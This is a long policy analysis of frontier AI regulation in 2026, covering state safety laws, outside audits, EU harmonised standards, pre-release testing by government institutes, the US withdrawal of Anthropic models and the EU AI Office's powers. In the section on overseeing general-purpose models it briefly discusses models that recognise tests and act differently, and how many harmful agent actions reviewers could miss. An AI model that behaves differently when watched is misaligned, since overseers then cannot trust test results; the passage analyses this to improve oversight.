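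CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were state measures: the three laws above, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the vetoed SB 1047. The others were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS recorded which duties each contained, then compared whom they bound and which models, risks and harms they covered.

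All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures. They differ mostly in scope. SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. The EU's scope is wider than the states', and its definition of a serious incident includes a single death, whereas the American bills define catastrophe by dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

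CSIS doubts that the EU exported its rules, arguing that the same people and companies shaped most of the frameworks at about the same time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code.

This explanation is convincing, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that these duties work, because the nine frameworks have overlapping authors and so are not independent judgements. CSIS itself describes the shared measures as a minimum that everyone involved could accept. The sample also leaves out national laws from Asia, including South Korea's safety duties. The comparison is most useful to a government writing its own rules as a guide to what leading developers already accept, so adopting the four common duties would add little to those companies' work.

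### Whether outsiders should check the work

The hardest argument has been over independent evaluators. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped this requirement and requires developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators. New York's bill also included audits when it passed in June 2025, as McKay reported in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*, but they were removed before the final text. Governor Kathy Hochul's stated objection was that the bill as a whole imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier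 AI Developers* (2026).

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois kept the audit requirement and became the first state with one. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

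The EU Code requires signatories to have outside evaluators test what a model can do, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. These evaluators might find a danger that the company's own tests had missed. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company that followed a poor one could still get a clean report.

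Companies argued that the EU requirement went beyond the AI Act, which leaves developers free to evaluate models internally. Their argument has some support in the Act's wording. There are also practical reasons for caution, because few people have the skills to do this work and giving each additional outsider access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. CSIS adds that duties and penalties for evaluators could discourage independent researchers from entering the field. The final Illinois Act, however, penalizes only developers.

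Bengio replies that companies should not "grade their own homework". When a developer finds a serious problem just before a release, the employees who decide whether to delay it work for the company that would lose sales. An outside evaluator has less reason to ignore the problem. But it isn't fully independent if the developer chooses and pays it, as in Illinois, and it may hope to be hired again the following year. A regulator could reduce this dependence by approving or assigning evaluators.

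The objection about scarce skills is strongest when a duty starts at once, and Illinois has partly answered it by delaying its duty about 18 months. The EU's exemption is riskier because developers who can skip outside evaluation whenever they can't find an evaluator have little reason to help the profession grow. A time limit would keep the exemption's practical benefit without making it permanent.

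### Whether the frameworks have changed anything

California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore made an existing practice compulsory. Its effect is hard to isolate because developers might have published their 2026 frameworks anyway.

Independent ratings collected by CSIS suggest that publishing a framework is much easier than managing risk well. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. The highest score SaferAI gave any company for risk management was 34%. On a tracker of the Seoul commitments, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Most of these grades predate the binding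 laws, so they are evidence about voluntary promises. Like the scores for the White House promises, they depend on what companies disclose.

CSIS concludes that binding rules are needed but will not be enough, because skilled attackers can often get past current safeguards even at companies that follow their own procedures.

The incident reports should provide better evidence. The Commission published a reporting template for companies in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). In the three states, individual reports are exempt from public records laws. California must start publishing annual summaries in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The summaries will combine and anonymise the incidents, so the public may learn how many there were but not which developers had them.

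## Turning duties into technical standards

A law may require a company to manage the risks of its AI system without saying how. A technical standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it, what to record and what to show an inspector. A standard for bicycle frames, for example, might specify a load and the number of times a machine must apply it. AI standards are harder to write because the duties include protecting people's rights and keeping humans in control, and engineers have little experience measuring either.

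### What a company gains by following a standard

European *harmonised standards* carry the most legal weight. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write them. The two set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021, and national standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the company has broken the law.

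Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, though few small firms will want to go without one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, a company may interpret the legal text for itself, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its interpretation is correct.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI: who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how the organisation corrects its mistakes. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, as they did with Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that the company has a working process, but it is weak evidence of how any particular model behaves.

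The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system and ruled it unsuitable, partly because "risk" means different things in the two documents. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so losing customers counts. In the AI Act, risk concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. A firm that sells hiring software could manage the risks to its own objectives well and still treat applicants unfairly.

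In the United States, the main document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets companies choose their own tests and limits. The framework is voluntary, but states can give it legal weight. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, for example, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Because NIST is a government agency, a new administration can change the framework. The 2025 AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

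Britain has concentrated on helping companies find and use standards. The AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory, offers training and a searchable catalogue. Catalogue entries, such as the one for *Trusted data transactions*, show whether a standard is still a draft. The government also wants a larger market for *AI assurance*, in which independent firms check other companies' systems. Its September 2025 roadmap proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do the checking, along with an £11 million innovation fund. But no British law requires frontier developers to hire these firms, which is the verification gap that the Commons committee identified.

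Singapore's AI Verify provides software for testing conventional models for fairness, explainability and robustness, and a checklist of questions about a company's procedures. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models. AI Verify sets no minimum ethical standard, so a company can't use it to determine whether its system performs well enough.

China sets pass marks in its national standards, which are either mandatory or "recommended". The labelling standard is mandatory and requires, for instance, that the height of a visible label on an image be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. The 2025 security standard for generative services is only recommended, but a company that fails its tests is unlikely to complete the filing process, so the distinction matters less than the names suggest. China's government can set numerical limits for a chatbot's answers because it decides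 which answers are acceptable, but nobody has an equally clear rule for whether a model is safe.

### Human oversight of a scan reader

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 14 doesn't specify how a provider can prove that a system meets these requirements.

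A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to help turn legal duties into technical requirements. DIN, Germany's standards body, released it for comment in August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft contains requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*). BSI consulted on the same text because it remains a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts still help to write standards for an EU law that isn't part of British law.

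When the European Commission reviews a standard, it checks that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that others can reproduce the tests. Suppose the maker of a tool that looks for tumours in breast scans wants evidence that meets these criteria. It shows 20 radiologists a set of scans with the tool's suggestions, 40 of which it has deliberately made wrong. The radiologists catch the mistake in 680 of their 800 readings of those 40 scans, or 85%. Another 20 radiologists read the same 40 scans without suggestions and get 736 of 800 readings right, or 92%. The wrong suggestions therefore reduce accuracy by about seven percentage points.

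The maker might then redesign the screen so that radiologists record their own opinion before they see the tool's, repeat the test with new participants, and include the results of both tests in its technical documentation. Someone still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable, but an inspector can repeat the test, and a regulator can weigh the extra mistakes against the tumours the tool helps doctors find.

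### Human oversight of a general-purpose model

Article 14 covers high-risk systems and does not apply to a general-purpose model on its own. The model's developer may still have to assess the risk of losing control of the model, and may want to show that people can notice and stop harmful actions by agents built on it.

Human oversight is harder to standardize when an AI system has open-ended uses. A system that reads scans has one kind of user, who answers one kind of question. An agent's overseer might be a nurse, a programmer or a pupil, and an agent working overnight may have no overseer at all. If the agent takes 400 steps and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the approvals take over an hour, and most people will soon click "yes" without reading. The developer could ask for approval only of risky steps, but would then need a definition of "risky" that works for hospital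 records, software and homework. A milder version of this problem arose in Singapore's 2025 assurance pilot, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. The testers had to work out what mattered in each application before they could test it.

Tests for general-purpose models also become outdated quickly. Published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. A model may also become good enough to pass every test, or to detect that it is being tested. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request for standards and the publication of the human oversight draft, while developers release new models every few months. It would therefore be better for a standard for these models to specify how to design and update tests than to list the questions.

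The hardest problem is that there is no agreed measure of severe risk. Suppose the developer plants 1,000 harmful actions among an agent's ordinary ones, and its reviewers catch them all. With no failures in *n* independent trials, statisticians put the upper limit of the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*. The reviewers might therefore still miss

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

of such actions. If agents built on the model take ten million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful actions a day, of which up to three could get past the reviewers. Three unwanted emails would be a nuisance, but three intrusions into a power company's network could be a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the planted actions resemble the real ones, which is doubtful if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

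A regulator can judge the scan reader against radiologists' usual error rate, but there is no such baseline for catastrophes that have never happened. The American state laws define how bad a catastrophe must be, but not how likely it may be before a developer has to act. Engineers on a standards committee can't set that probability limit, because it is a political decision about how much danger the public should accept.

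### Standards for frontier models and agents in 2026

Article 40 of the AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) allows harmonised standards for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the Commission's 2025 request for standards covers only high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable models instead rely on the Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

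The European Commission has begun to publish more detailed explanations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's commitment to make people within a company responsible for systemic risk. It separates four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also includes a checklist that an inspector could use to confirm that the manager who wants to launch a model isn't the only person judging whether it is safe. The guidance is most concrete on company organisation, probably because other dangerous industries have decades of practice to copy in this area.

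International standards are at an earlier stage. The ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The projects include guidance on the risks of generative AI, a series on testing, and a common set of data for incident reports, which could help a government compare reports from different developers. None of the major projects on the list is specifically about frontier models or agents.

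More specific work has come from government agencies. NIST published a second draft of guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models in January 2025. In February 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on how to secure and identify agents. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, turned a British government code on AI cybersecurity into a technical specification in 2025. Companies have meanwhile agreed on ways to connect agents to tools, most notably the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024. They had a commercial reason to agree on this, because agents are more useful when they work with everyone's software, but they have no similar incentive to agree on how to prove that an agent is safe.

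Gaps in technical standards weaken the laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. If no suitable standard exists for a danger, a developer can comply by describing its own methods.

### How late the European standards are

The Commission first requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before legislators had finished the AI Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the Commission's new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the main high-risk duties were originally due to begin. Even on that schedule, companies would have had almost no time to use the standards.

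| Duty | European standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Comments closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

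The first of these tells providers how to set up and document their quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a fundamental step towards compliance, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force since 14 October. It took about nine months to go from public comment to publication. At that pace, the human oversight standard would appear in the first half of 2027, in time for the postponed duties on hiring tools that December. The accuracy standard has much less room for delay because, according to DIN, drafting started only this August.

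In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the effort of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no international standard had covered. The drafts also needed a lot of revision. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

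EU legislators responded by postponing the high-risk duties, while the standards bodies shortened their procedure. National members normally voted on a standard after public comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an emergency measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in the comment stage, leaving the remaining comments for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* has since made direct publication the default for European standards in general, with a vote only if the text needs technical changes.

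This saves months, but a company may have to build its product around a standard whose known faults will be corrected later. The Commission could instead write its own "common specifications", which would also give a presumption of conformity. A provider that departed from them would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to write any unless the finished standards proved inadequate, but it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

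### Who writes the standards

The Ombudsman had opened an inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group objected that private organisations were writing rules with legal effect behind closed doors. By its count, reported in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society.

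The European Commission replied with a survey of the committee's working groups, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures may be accurate, because the campaigners may have counted some self-described independents as consultants. Outsiders can't check this, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

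The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that technical specifications must be written by people who know how the systems work and that companies are their main users. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups can also join the working groups, and the EU helps pay for their standards work. The small-business group chairs the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. But these groups are only observers on the main committee, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). They can attach a formal opinion to a draft for voters to read, but this has less influence when there is no final vote.

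The argument from expertise is strong for deciding how to simulate a blurred scan, but much weaker for deciding how many mistakes a hospital should tolerate, because patients have as much at stake in that decision as the manufacturer.

Public access to the standards is also disputed. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts this for standards referenced in the Official Journal, but not for drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect and releasing them could harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the choices.

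The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be an easy first step and would let outsiders judge how far industry dominates the committee.

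## Testing models before release and restricting dangerous ones

To keep a dangerous model off the market, a government has to get access to it, test it, judge whether the result is acceptable, and act if it isn't. A problem at one step weakens the steps after it. A good test standard is of little use without access to the model, and a tester who has the model for three days will miss things that a month would reveal. If nobody has decided how much danger is too much, a worrying result may lead only to an argument with the developer.

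Governments differ in which of these steps they can force on an unwilling developer.

| | Getting access | Limit for judging the result | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Voluntary | None published | No power over models in force; a clause of October 2026 would add some |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary | A classified benchmark for hacking ability | Export controls |
| EU | Compulsory on request | The duties in the AI Act | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall, backed by fines |
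| China | Compulsory for public chatbots, through filing | Pass marks, mostly on content | Officials can withhold the filing number |
| South Korea | The ministry can inspect | The duties in the AI Basic Act | Corrective orders, backed by small fines |
| Japan | Voluntary; penalties planned | Not yet decided | Advice only; orders planned |

Singapore, India, Canada and Australia rely on guidance, which gives no one the right to demand access to a model. The US government is unusual in that it cannot require access to a model but can force its withdrawal, so it could act against a model it has never tested.

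### AISI and its voluntary access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 with £100 million. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI cannot demand access to a model, set a pass mark or delay a release. The leading laboratories have voluntarily let it test their models before release.

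At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. Rowe's *MPs on AI* summarises a report by the Commons science committee, which found that the institute had been unable to get some of these models by the following spring. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused and publish their reasons, hoping that embarrassment would make them comply. It did not ask for a legal right of access.

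Developers have reasons to cooperate, since AISI's scientists may find a flaw before criminals do and a company can tell its customers that a government has examined the model. But a company that volunteers a model chooses which version to hand over, how long testers have and whether they can test it without its filters. A right of access would need to specify these terms. Otherwise, a developer could comply by giving AISI an unfinished version for only a few days.

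### CAISI's five agreements

CAISI, the American counterpart, works in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. By mid-2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. Under these agreements, CAISI assesses what a model can do and what that means for national security before the public can use it.

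The five companies, which do not include Meta, build most of the leading American models. No statute requires them to keep taking part, but a developer that turns CAISI down is refusing a government that buys its products, controls its exports and can put pressure on it in other ways. The British government, which runs AISI, lacks that leverage over American companies. They are therefore under more pressure to accept voluntary testing from CAISI than from AISI, as two developers learned in June 2026.

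### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations. The company itself had tested the model and judged it too good at hacking for general release. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help.

Outsiders found it hard to judge how dangerous Mythos was. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Specialists could not settle the matter two months after the announcement, so a regulator with a few weeks before a launch would also have had to decide on incomplete evidence.

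The White House initially responded by considering a strict licensing system. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models with significant security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that, under section 3, the national security agencies must build a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at hacking. They must then design a voluntary framework through which a developer may ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model up to 30 days before release. The order also creates a voluntary clearinghouse in which AI companies and operators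 of critical infrastructure can work together on software flaws, according to Just Security.

Section 3(c) rules out the stricter reading because it provides that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights).

A government that gets a model 30 days before release can test it and also use it to find and fix holes in its own systems before attackers get the same tool. How much this helps depends on how quickly officials can make repairs. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a British monitoring service has cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. In a 30-day window, a department that takes eight days could fix most of the weaknesses it found in the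 first three weeks, while one that takes 50 days could fix none in time.

Developers cannot work out in advance whether a planned model will exceed the limit on the classified benchmark, although they can with a compute threshold. A fair argument for secrecy is that a public benchmark would encourage companies to train their models to score just under the limit. But only the questions need to be secret, so the government could publish the kinds of ability it measures, how long a review takes and what happens to a model above the limit.

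### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models.

Accounts of what the government did that day appear to conflict. CSIS describes a directive that blocked access to both models for non-U.S. citizens. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. But Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that the administration forced Anthropic to pull both models from the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise says the government revoked public access to Fable.

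The accounts are consistent if CSIS and the Brennan Center describe the legal order and the other two describe its effect. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States. A company that sells subscriptions online does not normally check its customers' citizenship, so it could obey such an order at short notice only by switching the model off for everyone. That is most likely why Americans lost access too. The Brennan Center probably mentions only Fable 5 because that was the model ordinary people had been using.

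Both models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Fable 5 had been public for three days and then unavailable for 19.

The motive is also disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the action to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very alarmed by the model and were punishing Anthropic, which they had been feuding with for almost a year. Anthropic had insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and the government had responded by calling the company a supply chain risk.

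Later events suggest that the feud was not the whole explanation. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted, according to the risk analysts RANE (2026). OpenAI had no comparable quarrel over military safeguards. It complied but objected to making such vetting "the long-term default". Lee, who had wondered whether Anthropic was a special case, took the GPT-5.6 decision as a sign of a general policy.

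The feud may still have affected how the government treated the two companies. Anthropic lost a product that was already on sale, while OpenAI could plan a smaller launch. Timing could also explain the difference, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6. A published finding on each model would have helped outsiders judge which explanation was right.

### Whether the result is a licensing system

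Lawfare calls the outcome a licensing system in practice, and groups on both sides of American politics have reached similar conclusions. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation, predicted in early June that the order would lead to involuntary preapproval, and by the end of the month it considered its prediction correct.

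Just Security takes the contrary view on legal grounds, arguing that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence by executive order alone, because that would require an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly stop an attempt without either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also takes section 3(c) seriously and reads it as the end of the idea of "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. It still thinks the order is more useful than President Biden's, because any future compulsory system would need a benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous.

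Both sides are partly right. The order does not create a licensing requirement, but the export controls put pressure on developers. Those controls are backed by statute, and the government had just shown it would use them. After 12 June, a developer asked to limit a release could guess that refusing might lead to export controls.

"Licensing" is too generous a word for this, because developers bear the burden of a licence without the certainty that usually comes with it. A licence applicant normally knows what to submit, how long the decision will take, what standard applies and where to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, and was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions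 without clear rules.

RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays so far are weak evidence for that, because Fable 5 returned in under three weeks. Uncertainty may do more damage than the delays. A hospital or bank will hesitate to build on a model that could be withdrawn suddenly, and its managers cannot estimate the risk because nobody has told them what triggers a withdrawal.

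On 9 October Trump's new AI task force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This requirement would fill a gap in federal policy, but like a licence, it will need a basis in statute to be enforceable against a developer that refuses to comply.

### Britain loses its access and regains it

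In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it, according to Stan. American officials wanted to make sure their own systems were secure before any partner saw the models. One of them told Politico that the US made the request "because they're American companies".

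Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test these models either.

Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but this is a poor substitute for testing it before release. The customer's version has filters that hide some of what the model can do, and the testers' findings come too late to change the launch.

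The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried by The Straits Times. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muncaster describes the earlier American position as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States, whereas Politico had reported a request to two companies. AISI regained access after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

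In 2024 AISI needed only the developers' consent to test models before release, and some withheld it. By the autumn of 2026 it needed the American government's consent as well. A British law could compel a reluctant company to allow testing if it wanted to sell in Britain. The law would be less effective if the American government refused consent, because the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments, and few American developers would disobey their own.

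In a speech on 12 October, the British minister Narayan told developers to listen when their own scientists warn of serious dangers, and said "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This is good advice, but Britain still left developers to judge whether they could control the risks and to decide whether to release the system.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

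The AI Office can compel every step once a general-purpose model is on the EU market. The AI Act gives it these powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce.

Under Article 91, the Office can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, which can include its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can prompt such an evaluation by issuing an alert.

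Under Article 93, the Office can then require the developer to meet its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before taking these measures, the Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Office then makes binding.

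A developer that withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's largest penalty is $1 million per violation.

Suppose the Office receives a Model Report that understates a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Officials could ask for the full test results and, if these were inadequate, commission an outside laboratory to repeat the tests on a version of the model without filters. If the laboratory found a serious danger, officials could require better safeguards or withdrawal of the model. Unlike the events of June in Washington, each stage has a legal basis and gives the company a way to respond.

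The European sequence is likely to be much slower, however. A request, a dialogue, an evaluation and a hearing could easily take months, and leading developers replace their models every few months. The Act also does not require approval before release. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must send its Model Report before release, but it may launch the model while officials are still reading the report. The Office's powers are best suited to correcting a developer that persistently neglects its duties. An emergency, such as the sudden discovery that a model is helping thousands of hackers, would test whether the Office can act faster.

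The Office has held these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will use the strongest of them. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though this extension matters less each month as newer models replace the old ones.

### The clause in Britain's cyber bill

Britain began to seek compulsory powers of its own in October 2026, in a bill about cyber security rather than AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules requiring operators of essential services to protect their computer networks. It extends those rules to data centres, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium firms that run other organisations' IT systems, as a minister explained in a Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief. The bill covers any organisation that provides a relevant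 service in Britain, wherever it is established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

On 12 October the UK government said it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks, including loss of control, and was interested in how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. On 19 October ministers put forward an amendment. Its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry. The package would also limit information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Australia.

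The clause would give officials broader powers than that purpose might suggest. Elle Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that officials could inspect AI companies and their products and order developers to carry out tests, with few limits on how they used these powers. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

As Smith describes it, the clause would apply to AI developers through their customers. Suppose a British electricity company, which already has to protect its network, plans its repairs with an agent built on an American model. The model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers to the company, so the government could ask the developer for tests. The same could happen if the company had downloaded an open-weight model, even though the developer might not know that the company uses it.

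This route fits the British habit of regulating AI through its uses, and it has the same weakness. A modest model that helps run a power station could bring its developer under the clause, while the developer of a far more capable model might stay outside it as long as no essential service relied on that model. In practice, the leading models are so widely used that their developers would probably all qualify. It is less clear whether officials could examine a model still in training, since no essential service would rely on it yet.

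Smith's main objection is that Parliament has too little chance to scrutinise the new power, and the bill's timetable supports this. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June, and the Lords held their committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. Ministers therefore introduced their first real power over AI developers after both Houses had finished examining the bill line by line. Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the power. Parliament will also have little influence over the details set in secondary legislation, which it can normally accept or reject but not amend.

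Smith also worries that the clause will delay British access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are a useful warning, but they are hard to attribute to AI regulation alone. Britain had no law on frontier models at the time, so other causes must explain most of its 7%. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU gives, at most, a rough idea of the effect stricter rules might have.

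Security companies were more receptive to the idea and worried mostly about definitions. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that compulsory incident reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and what counts as an incident. She added that companies need to monitor their AI agents as they run, or they will report breaches months after they happen, as with Australia's Medicare portal.

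The clause does not include an emergency shutdown power. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one for the Commons report stage in June. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* reproduces the text, which would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta also wanted ministers to consider kill switches in the bill. The government rejected the idea in September, and in November the Commons business committee still listed a power to stop models among the ten gaps.

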